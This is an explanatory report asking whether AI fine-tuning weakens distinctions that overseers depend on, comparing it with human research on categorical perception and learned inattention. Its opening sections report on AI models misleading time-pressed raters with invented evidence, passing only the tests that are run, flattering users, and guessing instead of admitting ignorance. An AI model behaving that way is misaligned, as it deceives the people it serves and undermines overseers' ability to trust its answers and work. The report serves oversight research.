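# Does fine-tuning erase distinctions that overseers need AI models to keep?

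## What does it mean for a model to lose a distinction?

Fine-tuning means training an already trained AI model further, towards a narrower objective. Companies use it to turn a general predictor of text into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. This training scores the model on some differences between situations but not others, and some of the unscored differences matter to overseers, the people or systems that check what a model does and correct it. Psychologists have long studied a parallel in people called categorical perception, in which people tell two items apart more easily when the items belong to different categories than when they belong to the same one. If fine-tuning changes models in a similar way, overseers may come to depend on distinctions that training has weakened.

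A distinction, as used here, is a difference between two kinds of situation that a system could represent or act on. Suppose a model answers a question about a long story, argues for its answer, and earns a reward whenever a rater with a few minutes to spare approves. The rater approves correct answers with sound arguments, but also wrong answers with invented evidence that there is no time to look up. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three quantities in such a case: whether the answer is correct, whether the rater approves it, and the automatic score, learned from raters' verdicts, that training increases. That score is the training signal, a term that covers whatever a training process scores. Here, true answers and false but convincing ones score the same, so the signal does not reflect the distinction the overseer cares about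 most.

### Training, representation and readout

A language model is a neural network, a long series of calculations that use billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text split into short pieces, called tokens, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Pretraining adjusts the weights until the predictions fit a very large body of text. The resulting base model has learned the distribution of language in that text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that such text inevitably contains errors and half-truths. Nobody tells the network which distinctions to learn at this stage. Any difference that helps predict the next token is worth representing, and that often includes whether a writer is careful or careless, joking or serious.

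The stages after pretraining are called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual order as supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses, followed by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated answers more likely. Three methods recur in the literature.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. For each prompt, it raises the probability that the model assigns to the example answer, token by token.

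Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen reference copy of the model. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses the same kind of data but first fits a reward r to the raters' choices, then trains the model to produce answers with high reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the standard formula for the fit, in which the probability that raters prefer answer a to answer b is σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. If raters pick a true answer and a convincing false one equally often, the two fitted rewards are equal.

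Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the raters with a check that a program can run, such as comparing the final answer to a math problem with the known solution.

The changes made by this training are easiest to describe in two parts, the representation and the readout. At each layer of the network, each token has a list of numbers, often thousands of them, that record how active the layer's units are. This list is the representation, and it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The readout turns the final representation into an output. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) note in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* that the last token's representation at the last layer directly sets the probabilities for the next token. A model can therefore lose a distinction either because the points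 for two kinds of input move close together or because the readout stops responding to the direction in which they differ.

### Erased, compressed and unused

A network with two units is enough to show the difference. It represents each claim as a point (x, y) in a plane. Of six convincing claims, three are true and lie at (3, 2), (4, 2) and (5, 2), and three are false and lie at (3, −2), (4, −2) and (5, −2). Before fine-tuning, the readout computes a score of x + y, and the model asserts any claim that scores above 4. The true claims score 5, 6 and 7 and the false ones score 1, 2 and 3, so the model asserts exactly the true ones.

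Now suppose that fine-tuning rewards convincing answers, that x happens to track how convincing a claim is, and that the readout changes to use only x, with a threshold of 2. The model then asserts all six claims. The horizontal direction now determines the output, and the vertical direction has no effect on it. *Constraints on neural redundancy* (Hennig, Golub and colleagues, 2018), a study of how brain activity steers a cursor, calls two such directions "output-potent" and "output-null". Three things may have happened to the points during fine-tuning.

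| Outcome | True claims | False claims | Scores (x alone) | Vertical gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused | (3, 2), (4, 2), (5, 2) | (3, −2), (4, −2), (5, −2) | 3, 4, 5 for both groups | 4 |
| Compressed, and unused as well | (3, 0.2), (4, 0.2), (5, 0.2) | (3, −0.2), (4, −0.2), (5, −0.2) | 3, 4, 5 for both groups | 0.4 |
| Erased | (3, 0), (4, 0), (5, 0) | (3, 0), (4, 0), (5, 0) | 3, 4, 5 for both groups | 0 |

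The scores are the same in every row, so someone who sees only the output cannot tell which of the three changes has occurred. But they differ greatly in how easily they can be repaired. An unused distinction is still present in the representation but does not affect the output, and putting back the old readout, x + y, restores the old behaviour at once. A compressed distinction can also be recovered, but the difference in y is smaller than before. The readout x + 10y brings back the scores 5, 6, 7 and 1, 2, 3, but it also multiplies any noise in y by ten. If the noise is uniformly distributed between -0.5 and 0.5, classifying points by the sign of y produces no errors at the original gap and a 30% error rate at the compressed one. If the noise had shrunk by the same factor as the gap, nothing would be lost, so compression matters only relative to the spread of the points. An erased distinction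 cannot be recovered by any weight on y, because y no longer differs between the two groups.

Compression can also cause errors while the readout still uses the distinction. If the points move to their compressed positions but the score remains x + y and the threshold remains 4, the true claims score 3.2, 4.2 and 5.2, and the false ones score 2.8, 3.8 and 4.8. The model then leaves out the true claim that scores 3.2 and asserts the false one that scores 4.8.

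This report counts a distinction as erased only if no reader, however trained, can recover it from the model's representation. The failure of a single probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from a representation, is far from enough to show that. *LEACE* (2023), which presents a method for deleting a concept from a representation, calls a concept safe from a class of readers if none of them can predict it better than a constant guess. For linear readers, which only take weighted sums, the paper proves that this happens exactly when the groups have the same average position. Nonlinear readers may still be able to tell such groups apart. Suppose half the true claims sat at y = 2 and half at y = −2, with every false claim at y = 0. The averages would be equal, so every linear reader would fail, but a reader that squares y would separate the groups perfectly. *Kernelized Concept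 Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) also reports that protection against one kind of nonlinear reader does not carry over to others.

Information can be present in a system but unused. The philosopher Cameron Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto in *Representation in large language models* (2025). The map carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the printing works, but nobody navigates by the ink. Yetman therefore calls an internal state a representation of something only if the system can exploit the information and the state plays a causal part in behaviour. This report uses the term more loosely, for the whole pattern of activity, so a distinction can be present in a representation but unused. An output computed from a representation cannot contain more information about a distinction than the representation does. If the distinction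 has been erased from the representation, the output cannot reflect it, but an output may also fail to reflect a distinction that the representation still contains.

### Five distinctions that overseers rely on

- An answer may be true, or raters may merely approve of it.
- A model may have good grounds for an answer, or it may have guessed.
- A request may be harmful, or it may merely resemble a harmful one in wording, as "how do I kill this process?" does when a programmer asks it.
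- An action may have the user's authorisation or lack it, even where the command (deleting a folder, say) is identical.
- A program may solve the problem, or it may merely pass the tests that someone happens to run.

Ordinary training signals can miss these distinctions. In their programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests, which they chose to resemble the quick checks that human evaluators write, but counted it as correct only if it passed all the tests, 34 on average. Ordinary exam marking favours guessing. Kalai and colleagues observe that if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none, a model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting it doesn't know. A lucky guess also earns the same point as a well-founded answer. Similarly, a reward that depends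 only on whether the task got done doesn't distinguish authorised actions from unauthorised ones.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe the problem in its most general form. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault, and a second component, the reporter, that answers questions about the vault. One possible reporter gives answers based on what the AI has worked out about the vault, while another gives the answers that a person watching the camera would believe. The two agree on every training example where the person judges correctly, so they have identical loss (the error that training tries to reduce), and the data give no reason to prefer the first, honest reporter. Their answers differ only when a thief has tampered with the camera in a way the person cannot detect.

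### The worry as an argument

The concern that fine-tuning wears such distinctions down has five steps.

1. Learning categories shrinks the differences that the categories ignore.
2. Fine-tuning is a kind of category learning.
3. The training signal ignores some differences that matter for safety.
4. So fine-tuning shrinks those differences.
5. So the model misbehaves in the situations where they matter.

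Each step can fail separately, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, argue on theoretical grounds that a network that learns categories efficiently must expand its representation near the boundaries between them and contract it elsewhere. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) contrasts accounts in which learning warps the representation with structural accounts, in which breaks in the input's format produce the warping whether or not the model has learned a category. If a structural account is correct, training may not be the cause of an uneven representation found after training.

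Fine-tuning most resembles category learning when the training signal sorts answers into good and bad. SFT instead trains the model to produce particular words, and two answers that a rater would group together still differ in nearly every token. DPO and RLHF normally constrain the model to stay close to a reference copy, which creates some pressure to keep differences that the preferences ignore.

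Whether the training signal ignores a given difference is an empirical question, and the answer varies. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error that human judges introduce into training. But developers combine many signals, and one may score a difference that another ignores. OpenAI, for example, lists correctness among the things it takes into account. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that raters' preference for agreement depends partly on whether the user's claim is valid, so raters do not always ignore truth. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) argues that sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is largely in place before preference training begins, so raters may not be its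 only source.

Even if all three premises hold, the shrinkage could be too small to matter. Fine-tuning starts from a representation that pretraining built, and one stage or dataset may require a difference that is irrelevant to another.

The last step, from shrinkage to misbehaviour, is the least secure. A readout can compensate for a smaller gap, as x + 10y did above. Also, a reward that doesn't distinguish true answers from false ones does not by itself make false answers more likely. In the idealised version of RLHF that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor that depends only on its reward, then rescales. Two answers with equal rewards therefore keep their original odds, so a true answer that was three times as likely as a convincing false one before training is still three times as likely afterwards. For the false answer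 to gain, either the reward must favour it or the model must be a real network, whose shared weights prevent training from adjusting each answer independently. OpenAI describes what is probably a case of a reward favouring the wrong answers in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made the model noticeably more sycophantic. A model trained on such a reward can flatter its users even though its representation of what is true hasn't changed.

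## What does learning categories do to human perception?

The first step of the argument is that learning categories shrinks the differences the categories ignore, and the evidence for it comes from experiments on people. Goldstone and Hendrickson's *Categorical perception* (2009) describes a classic study in which Liberman and colleagues played listeners artificial syllables that ran in equal physical steps from "be" through "de" to "ge". Listeners told two syllables apart best when the two were on opposite sides of a boundary between consonants.

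The strictest theory of this result holds that listeners compare only the categories of sounds. Suppose a listener hears one sound as "be" with probability p₁ and another as "be" with probability p₂, and must say which of the two a third sound matches. If there are only two categories and the listener uses no other information, the chance of a correct answer is (1 + (p₁ − p₂)²)/2. For two sounds that the listener always hears as "be", this is one half, the same as guessing. Goldstone and Hendrickson report that the prediction rarely holds, because both adults and infants discriminate sounds within a category at better than chance. So even in speech, the ignored differences are at most compressed, not erased.

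However, speech is poor evidence of what learning does to perception. Four-month-old infants already show sharper hearing in the same regions as adults, and languages may have placed their boundaries where hearing was already sharp. To isolate the effects of learning, researchers need categories that nobody already knows and a measurement of how people perceive the items without training.

### Training, testing and d′

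In the usual design, researchers make a set of items that vary along two dimensions and teach people to sort them into two categories, with feedback after each answer. The participants then take a test that doesn't mention the categories. Often they see two items, one after the other, and say whether the two are the same or different. The researchers compare their scores with those of untrained people, or with the same people's scores before training.

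Two terms for the effects of category learning, acquired distinctiveness and acquired equivalence, go back to work on rats around 1950. Lawrence rewarded rats, for example, for choosing the left runway when both runways were black and the right one when both were white. Whether chain curtains were present did not affect the reward. The rats later learned new tasks faster if the tasks depended on the feature that had mattered before. This is acquired distinctiveness, an improvement in telling things apart by the features that determine their category. Acquired equivalence is a decline in telling them apart by features that don't.

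When sorting things into categories, people can ignore two kinds of difference, and the experimental results differ between the two. People who sort squares by brightness can ignore size altogether. They can also ignore the difference between two bright squares of slightly different brightness, even though they are sorting by brightness.

A raw count of correct answers in a same-different test depends partly on how readily a person answers "different". The sensitivity measure d′ ("d prime") corrects for this. It uses the hit rate H, the share of differing pairs that the person calls different, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of identical pairs that the person calls different:

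d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. Someone with 70% hits and 20% false alarms has a d′ of 0.524 − (−0.842), or about 1.37. If training raises hits to 80% and leaves false alarms at 20%, d′ rises to 1.68. If training raises hits to 80% and false alarms to 30%, d′ stays at 1.37, because the person has only become more willing to answer "different".

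The symbol d, without the prime, measures the size of an effect. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

### Squares, organisms and chicks

*Influences of categorization on perceptual discrimination* (Goldstone, 1994) reports four experiments with this design and four training regimes. The best-known set of items was a grid of sixteen squares, with four sizes and four levels of brightness. Some people learned to separate the two darker levels from the two brighter ones and ignore size, others learned to sort by size and ignore brightness, and a control group had no training. Everyone then judged whether pairs of squares were identical. When the squares in a pair differed, they were neighbours in the grid, and Goldstone had deliberately made the steps between neighbours so small that people often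 missed the difference.

People who had sorted by a dimension became more sensitive to differences all along it than either the controls or people who had learned to ignore it. The gain was largest for the pair of stimuli on either side of the category boundary. Folstein, Palmeri and Gauthier (2014), in *Perceptual advantage for category-relevant perceptual dimensions*, put this boundary effect at d = 1.11 for brightness and 0.82 for size, both large.

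There was much less evidence of shrinking. Goldstone found only one case of acquired equivalence, a drop in sensitivity to brightness that Folstein and colleagues put at d = 0.73. It occurred with size and brightness, which are separable dimensions: people can easily attend to one and disregard the other. It did not occur with integral dimensions, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour, which people tend to see as one overall impression. Goldstone never found acquired equivalence within the relevant dimension. Two bright squares on the same side of the boundary did not become harder to tell apart, and in many of the trained groups they became easier to tell apart.

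Four years later, *Categorical Perception Effects Induced by Category Learning* (Livingston, Andrews and Harnad, 1998) reported nearly the reverse. Livingston and colleagues first tried to replicate a 1965 experiment that used black circles differing only in the angle of a wedge cut out of them. In that experiment, four people learned to call the two narrower wedges "bub" and the two wider ones "gug", and all four then discriminated best between wedges on opposite sides of the boundary. The replication failed. None of its six participants gave 50 correct answers in a row within 160 trials, and none showed the boundary effect. Livingston and colleagues used twenty copies of each slide, whereas the 1965 team had shown the same four slides repeatedly, and they suspected that the original participants had learned to recognise dust and scratches on those slides. Since nobody in the replication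 mastered the categories, they concluded that it had not tested the hypothesis, which is a weaker result than finding that learning has no effect.

Their next three experiments used items with more than one varying feature. Two used drawings of imaginary single-celled organisms, called Gexes and Zofs, which differed in hair length and head shape. Both features helped to separate the categories. In one of these experiments the two kinds shared no values on either feature, and in the other the middle values overlapped. The last experiment used drawings of the genitals of male and female day-old chicks, which the participants thought were the larynxes of two monkey species. After training, people rated the dissimilarity of pairs on a scale from 1 to 9. The table gives the trained group's average rating minus that of an untrained group, so a negative number means the pair looked more alike to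 trained people.

| Items | Pairs within the first category | Pairs within the second category | Pairs across the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms, no overlap | −1.27 | −1.76 | +0.40 (not significant) |
| Organisms, overlapping values | −1.25 | −0.76 (not significant) | +0.29 (not significant) |
| Chicks | −0.83 (male) | −1.21 (female) | −0.09 (not significant) |

Members of the same category came to seem more alike, while pairs from different categories seemed as different as before. Livingston and colleagues call this compression without expansion. The categories still became easier to separate, because each formed a tighter cluster and the distance between them stayed the same. For the chicks, the researchers estimated that the trained group gave more weight than the untrained group (0.69 versus 0.59) to a dimension of similarity dominated by the shape of the central structure,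 the cue that professional chick sexers use. The trained group gave less weight (0.33 versus 0.50) to another dimension, which reflected the height and spacing of the parts.

The groups were small, with eight trained people in the first organism experiment, nine in the second and ten in the chick experiment. Livingston and colleagues also used similarity ratings rather than discrimination scores, because two items can come to seem more alike while a person can still tell them apart. The compression they found could therefore have occurred without any loss of discrimination.

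### Why the experiments disagree

Livingston and colleagues suggested that the results differed because of how easy the items were to tell apart. Goldstone's neighbouring squares were barely distinguishable, so people could improve only by becoming more sensitive to the differences. The organisms were visibly different from the start, and the efficient way to sort them was to ignore the variation within each kind. The two teams also used different tests, so either the items or the tests might explain the disagreement.

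de Leeuw, Andrews and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Categorization on Perceptual Judgment are Robust across Different Assessment Tasks*, put both possibilities to the test. They used similarity ratings, same-different judgements and a task in which people match one item to one of two others, each with an easier and a harder set of items. More than 550 people took part. Andrews, de Leeuw and colleagues (2017), in *A Preliminary P-Curve Meta-Analysis of Learned Categorical Perception Research*, summarise the outcome: training had effects, but their pattern did not vary systematically with either the test or the difficulty of the items. The explanation was reasonable, and the largest direct test of it went against it.

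Folstein and colleagues instead compared earlier studies by the kind of item people sorted. They found acquired distinctiveness with almost every kind. They found acquired equivalence and the extra gain at the boundary mainly with faces and with simple dimensions such as size and brightness, and rarely with other complex objects. Many of these studies used morphing, in which software blends pictures to make a graded series. People who learn to divide a single series between two shapes have shown a clear boundary effect. This effect tends to disappear when researchers blend four or more objects into a space with several dimensions, some of which people have to ignore.

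One possible reason was that the dimensions of such a space are hard to separate. Folstein and colleagues therefore built a space from two properties that different areas of the brain process, the shape of an invented object and the angle at which it swept from side to side. Twenty-two students learned over two days to sort the objects by one property or the other, and took a same-different test before and after. Their sensitivity (d′) to differences in the property they had sorted by rose reliably, by about 0.58 standard deviations of the individual changes, as calculated from the published test statistic. Their sensitivity to differences in the other property did not change reliably (−0.09 on the same scale). Sensitivity rose no more for pairs that straddled the category boundary than for other pairs.

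The experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting effects as large as those Goldstone found, but not effects that were much smaller. It also had no untrained group, so a gain from practice at the test could have hidden a small loss on the irrelevant dimension. Despite these limitations, it counts against the idea that shrinking reliably appears when people can separate the dimensions. Folstein and colleagues suggest that faces may be special, that very distinctive objects may encourage people to form separate clusters, or that having any irrelevant variation to ignore may weaken the boundary effect.

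The order of training also matters. Hockema, Blair and Goldstone (2005), in *Differentiation for novel dimensions*, used a pair of integral dimensions that people in an earlier study had not learned to separate. They started with easy distinctions and gradually made them harder, and people became better at telling apart differences on the relevant dimension.

More recent experiments have found both kinds of change together. Lawrance, Schultz-Coulon and colleagues (2024), in *Shifting Perceptions*, trained 75 people to name four species of warbler until they were 90% correct. Software used similarity judgements, made before training and again in a second session 48 hours later, to infer a map of how each group saw the birds. After training, different species were further apart on the map and birds of the same species were closer together. The best performers ended with tighter clusters than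 the worst. Lawrance and colleagues note that the best performers seemed more sensitive before training began, so their tight clusters may be a sign that they were already perceptive as much as a cause of their good performance.

Pérez-Gay, Sicotte and colleagues (2025), in *Neural correlates of learned categorical perception of visual stimuli with local features*, used line drawings of fish whose fins, tails and mouths could indicate whether they were "Kailfish" or "Limfish". Everyone had 200 training trials, but only some people worked out the rule, so the researchers could compare learners with people who had seen just as many fish. After training, the 35 learners rated fish of different kinds 1.52 points further apart on a nine-point scale (d = 1.00), and fish of the same kind 1.17 points closer together (d = 0.63). The 57 people who failed to learn barely changed their ratings of fish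 of the same kind. Every learner reported relying on one feature, even where four features would have worked. The researchers explain the within-category compression as a loss of dimensions, in which people who attend to one fin stop counting the other differences when they judge how alike two fish are.

Andrews and de Leeuw point out in *Strengthening Visual Learned CP Research* that control groups in studies of learned categorical perception typically see the items much less than trained groups do. Familiarity with the items could therefore explain part of what looks like an effect of learning categories.

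### Perception or judgement?

The evidence so far consists of people's judgments about pairs of items, and learning categories may change those judgments without changing what people see. After an hour of hearing that two fish are both Limfish, a person may say they look more alike because they share a name. Memory could also produce the effect, since the first item in a same-different test has usually disappeared by the time the second appears. Goldstone and Hendrickson note that category membership better predicts how well people tell sounds apart when they have to remember the sounds for longer.

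In 2016, the psychologists Firestone and Scholl made the broadest version of this objection, arguing that no experiment had yet shown beliefs or knowledge changing perception itself, as opposed to attention beforehand or memory and judgement afterwards. Some findings on colour fit their view. Russian has different names for two ranges of blue, and Russian speakers distinguish blues across that line faster than English speakers do. The advantage disappears while they do a verbal task, but not while they do a spatial one. If the colours had come to look permanently different to them, the advantage should have survived both tasks.

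Livingston and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. If their participants had only been giving the answers they thought the experimenters wanted, they should have rated items with different names as less alike, and they did not. Similarity ratings also rose much more for some pairs within a category than for others, although the items in every such pair shared a name. These results make simple compliance unlikely, but the names may still have influenced the ratings in a subtler way.

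George and Oltean (2019), in *Disentangling the effects of attentional weighting and associative mediation in perceptual learning*, designed categories that separate the effect of names from the effect of attention. Each pattern had three features: A or B, P or Q, and X or Y. Patterns with A and P, or with B and Q, belonged to one category, and patterns with A and Q, or with B and P, belonged to the other. The third feature was irrelevant. Two patterns that differ in both relevant features, such as APX and BQX, therefore have the same name, while two that differ in one relevant feature and the irrelevant one, such as APX and AQY, have different names. If people use the names to tell patterns apart, the second pair should be easier to distinguish. If training has made them attend more to the relevant features, the first pair should be easier.

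The sizes of the two influences follow from people's sensitivity to four kinds of pair. Let R and I stand for sensitivity to a difference in one relevant feature and in the irrelevant feature, RR for a difference in both relevant features, and IR for a difference in one of each. Then:

R − I = attention + naming

RR − IR = attention − naming

Half the sum of the two left-hand sides gives the effect of attention, and half their difference gives the effect of naming. If both left-hand sides were 0.4, the effect of attention would be 0.4 and the effect of naming would be zero. Across three experiments, George and Oltean found an effect of attention but no evidence of an effect of naming. This is a good answer to the objection that people merely compare labels, but it doesn't answer Firestone and Scholl, who accept that knowledge can direct attention.

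Recordings of electrical activity from the scalp can show when the brain's response changes. In the fish experiment, learners showed a larger response between 80 and 140 milliseconds after a fish appeared, a stage that researchers associate with early vision. The more this response grew, the more a person's similarity ratings tended to change. But attention can also enlarge this early response. A later response, between 400 and 600 milliseconds, predicted the ratings better. Pérez-Gay and colleagues concede that later processes may have played a part because the features were so easy to name and locate, and that an hour of training is probably too little to change perception durably.

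Mertens, Colunga and Kim (2025), in *Labels Facilitate Categorical Perception Effects during Novel Category Learning*, also found a late effect. Their 41 participants learned to approach friendly aliens and avoid hostile ones, and the two kinds differed in the tilt of a striped eye. Half the participants also heard a made-up name for each kind. In same-different tests, people who heard names detected 80% of differences across the boundary and 76% of equal differences within a category. People who heard no names detected 78.8% and 78.6%, effectively the same. Names strengthened the categorical pattern in brain activity only from about 540 milliseconds onwards, which suggests that they influenced how people evaluated the aliens more than how they saw them. So names can matter in some tasks, even though George and Oltean found no effect of names in theirs.

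Other evidence suggests that the change outlasts the moment of judgement. Folstein and colleagues report that the advantage for a relevant dimension persists for several days without further training. In their earlier brain-imaging experiment, visual areas responded more distinctly to cars that differed along the relevant dimension, even during a task that didn't involve the categories. Another group's results were less clear. The most defensible reading is that category learning has a lasting effect on how much weight people give to a dimension. Whether that counts as a change in perception depends on how one distinguishes perception from attention.

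The dispute also leaves any fall in same-different scores ambiguous, since the distinction may be compressed or merely unused.

### Stretching and shrinking compared

Andrews and colleagues checked whether the published effects on vision could be due to chance and selective reporting. They collected 42 statistical results from 16 papers and examined the distribution of p-values among the 33 significant ones. Real effects produce many very small p-values, while flukes spread evenly below the threshold of 0.05. The distribution suggested that the effects were real but the experiments were weak, with an average chance of about 62% of detecting an effect. This estimate was higher for ratings and other subjective measures (79%) than for objective ones such as same-different accuracy (52%). If category names influenced people's ratings, that would produce such a gap, though the margins of error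 overlap widely. The analysis pooled every kind of effect, so it can't show whether the evidence is stronger for stretching or for shrinking.

*What have we learned about learned categorical perception*, a larger analysis, combines 70 experiments with 4,627 participants and estimates the two effects separately. Learning categories had a medium average effect on discrimination between categories (an improvement of d = 0.48) and an average effect of about zero on discrimination within them. There are strong signs that experiments were more likely to be published if they found the improvement between categories, so its true size is probably below 0.48. Publication bias probably affects the within-category results too, which makes an average of about zero even weaker evidence that learning shrinks differences within categories. Results vary greatly between experiments, mostly for unexplained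 reasons. The type of test made some difference. Same-different judgements tended to show better discrimination along the whole relevant dimension, as in the experiment with shape and motion.

Learning categories may still shrink differences within them, even if the average measured change is zero. As Andrews and colleagues explain, most designs cannot distinguish a gain only across the category boundary from a gain along the whole relevant dimension combined with a loss within categories. If training added 0.4 to d′ everywhere along that dimension but took 0.4 away from pairs within a category, only pairs across the boundary would show a change. Individual experiments, such as the one with the fish, have also found substantial compression in ratings.

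Still, acquired distinctiveness has broader support than shrinking. It has been found with squares, invented objects and faces, in both discrimination tests and ratings. Shrinking appears mostly in ratings, and in discrimination tests only with some materials, chiefly faces and simple separable dimensions. These results don't establish that learning categories generally shrinks the differences that don't matter to those categories. There is much better support for the weaker claim that such differences come to look smaller relative to the others. If training makes differences in brightness look 50% larger and leaves size alone, a size difference that once looked equal to a given brightness difference will look only two-thirds as large as the brightness difference, although people can detect the size difference as well as before.

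## What do trained people later fail to notice?

People taking same-different tests are told to look for differences. In most situations they are not, and a person who could see a difference if asked may keep overlooking it after it starts to matter. One cause is learned inattention, which is difficulty learning from a cue that used to be uninformative.

Psychologists first studied learned inattention in animals. Suppose a rat has learned that a tone predicts a shock, and the experimenter then adds a light that comes on with the tone. The rat learns little about the light, perhaps only because the light adds no new information. But if the light later begins to predict something different, the rat is slow to learn that too, which suggests that it has learned to ignore the light. Yim and Sloutsky (2013), in *The Role of Category Structure in Category Learning*, give an everyday human example.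 Someone who has learned to tell huskies from malamutes by eye colour, ignoring their ears, should then find it harder to learn to tell meerkats from prairie dogs by their ears.

### Classifying compared with predicting

Hoffman and Rehder (2010), in *The Costs of Supervised Classification*, asked whether this effect depends on how people learn. Their design, as described in *Predicting Learned Inattention from Attentional Selectivity and Optimization* (2019), used items with three features. Only feature 1 separated the two categories in the first phase, only feature 2 separated two new categories in the second, and only feature 3 separated the categories in the third.

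Some people learned by classification, where they saw a complete item and chose its category. Others learned by inference, where they saw the category name and two of the item's three features, and predicted the third. People can classify successfully by looking at a single feature, but those learning by inference have reason to look at all three, because they may have to predict any of them next. An eye tracker recorded where people looked, as a measure of what they attended to.

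When the relevant feature changed, the classification learners had more trouble with the new categories than the inference learners did. They were also much less likely to look at the newly relevant feature than they had been at the start of the experiment. If they had just not studied that feature, they should have looked at it about as often as beginners do, so they had learned to avoid it.

*Emerging Insights from Eye-Movement Research on Category Learning* (Rehder, Blair and colleagues, 2010) attributes the disadvantage to two causes. Classification learners attend so narrowly that they fail to store many of a category's features. When other features become relevant, learned inattention stops them from looking at those features.

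Rehder and colleagues report a related experiment in which inference learners looked at features they did not need for the current question only if they would have to predict those features on later trials. *Cognition of relational discovery* describes an experiment in which inference learning helped people discover relations among features and apply them to very different problems, but made them worse at the training task itself and at problems close to it.

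The 2019 paper also reports a new experiment, in which 38 students learned to sort cartoon creatures into Flurps and Jalets. One of the creatures' seven features, such as the tail, predicted the category perfectly. Five others predicted it 80% of the time, and the last was the same on every creature, so it couldn't help students sort them. After 30 training trials and a test, the perfect feature and the constant one swapped roles without warning.

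In some test creatures, the perfect feature pointed to one category and the remaining informative features pointed to the other. Before the swap, people followed the perfect feature on 88.4% of these creatures. After the swap, a previously useless feature gave the answer every time, but after 30 more trials people followed it on only 36.6% of them. The share of time they spent looking at that feature had fallen from 3.6% to 1.5% before the swap, and it did not rise reliably afterward.

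The researchers measured how widely each person spread their gaze by its entropy:

S = −Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of a trial that the person spends looking at feature i, and the researchers divided S by its largest possible value. The resulting score is 1 for someone who looks equally at all seven features, about 0.36 for someone who looks equally at two, and 0 for someone who looks at only one. Learned inattention depended both on how narrow a person's gaze was overall and on how much it narrowed during training.

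The drop from 88.4% to 36.6% probably overstates the effect of learned inattention. The feedback in the first phase named the perfect feature, but the feedback in the second phase did not. People could also do well by using the five imperfect features, and they still sorted 81.3% of the ordinary test creatures correctly. Everyone learned the first set of categories before the second, so the experiment cannot show how many people would have missed the new rule without that earlier training. Hoffman and Rehder's comparison with inference learners is better evidence that the way people learn affects what they later notice.

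The impairment can also pass quickly. Yim and Sloutsky taught 33 adults to recognise artificial flowers by one of six coloured shapes, then moved the relevant shape to another position. Accuracy fell significantly just after the change, but the average over the whole second phase (87%) was not significantly different from that of the first (92%). Each phase had only 32 learning trials, so most people found the new feature within minutes.

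A second group of 42 adults showed no significant drop in accuracy when two of the six shapes were relevant. On most trials they looked mainly at one of the two relevant shapes, so they may have had a better chance of finding a useful shape, rather than having spread their attention more widely.

### What people never stored

A person who ignores a feature during training may remember it but give it no weight, or may never have stored it. Vance, Darby and Weichart (2025), in *Gaze Insights into Partially-Encoded Representations of Objects and Categories*, tried to tell these possibilities apart. They taught 120 students to sort amoeba-like organisms with five parts. One part predicted the species perfectly and the other four imperfectly. The students then had to distinguish parts they had seen in training from similar-looking new ones.

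The 74 students who sorted by the perfect part were 15 percentage points less accurate at recognising the other four parts than at recognising that one. The 28 students who used all the parts showed no such difference. This suggests that the first group had stored less about the other four parts, rather than storing everything and discounting those parts when sorting. The longer a student had looked at a part during training, the better they recognised it later. Vance and colleagues also predicted students' choices better with a model in which memories were incomplete than with one in which memories were complete and only the final decision was selective.

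Training like this can leave permanent gaps in what people remember about past cases without impairing their ability to examine new ones. Students who never looked at a creature's tail can't later answer a question about it, however hard they try, but they could still see the neglected parts of the next organism if they chose to look.

### Children, radiologists and the effect of the task

People can miss things they have never been trained to ignore. Plebanek and Sloutsky (2017) showed 35 adults and 34 children aged four and five a red shape and a green shape, one on top of the other, and told them to attend to one colour. After a brief gap, another pair appeared, and the participants said whether anything had changed. Association for Psychological Science's *Children Notice Information That Adults Miss* reports that adults noticed 94% of changes to the shape they were attending to, and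 children noticed 86%. But children noticed 77% of changes to the other shape, while adults noticed 63%. The children were not just more inclined to answer "different", because that would have raised their score on both kinds of change.

In a second experiment, the same adults and children searched drawings of creatures for one feature, such as an X on the body. The two groups later remembered that feature equally well. For features they hadn't been told to look for, such as the tails, children were 72% accurate and adults 59%.

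These results concern instructions and age more than category training. In Medical Xpress' *Warning to adults* (2019), Sloutsky accounts for them by saying that young children cannot concentrate as adults do because their prefrontal cortex is immature, and that adults have no trouble spreading their attention when they need to. A later paper, *Directing Attention Shapes Learning in Adults but Not Children*, supports this account. Adults learned pictures much better when the task directed them to the pictures, while children aged seven to nine learned them about equally well either way.

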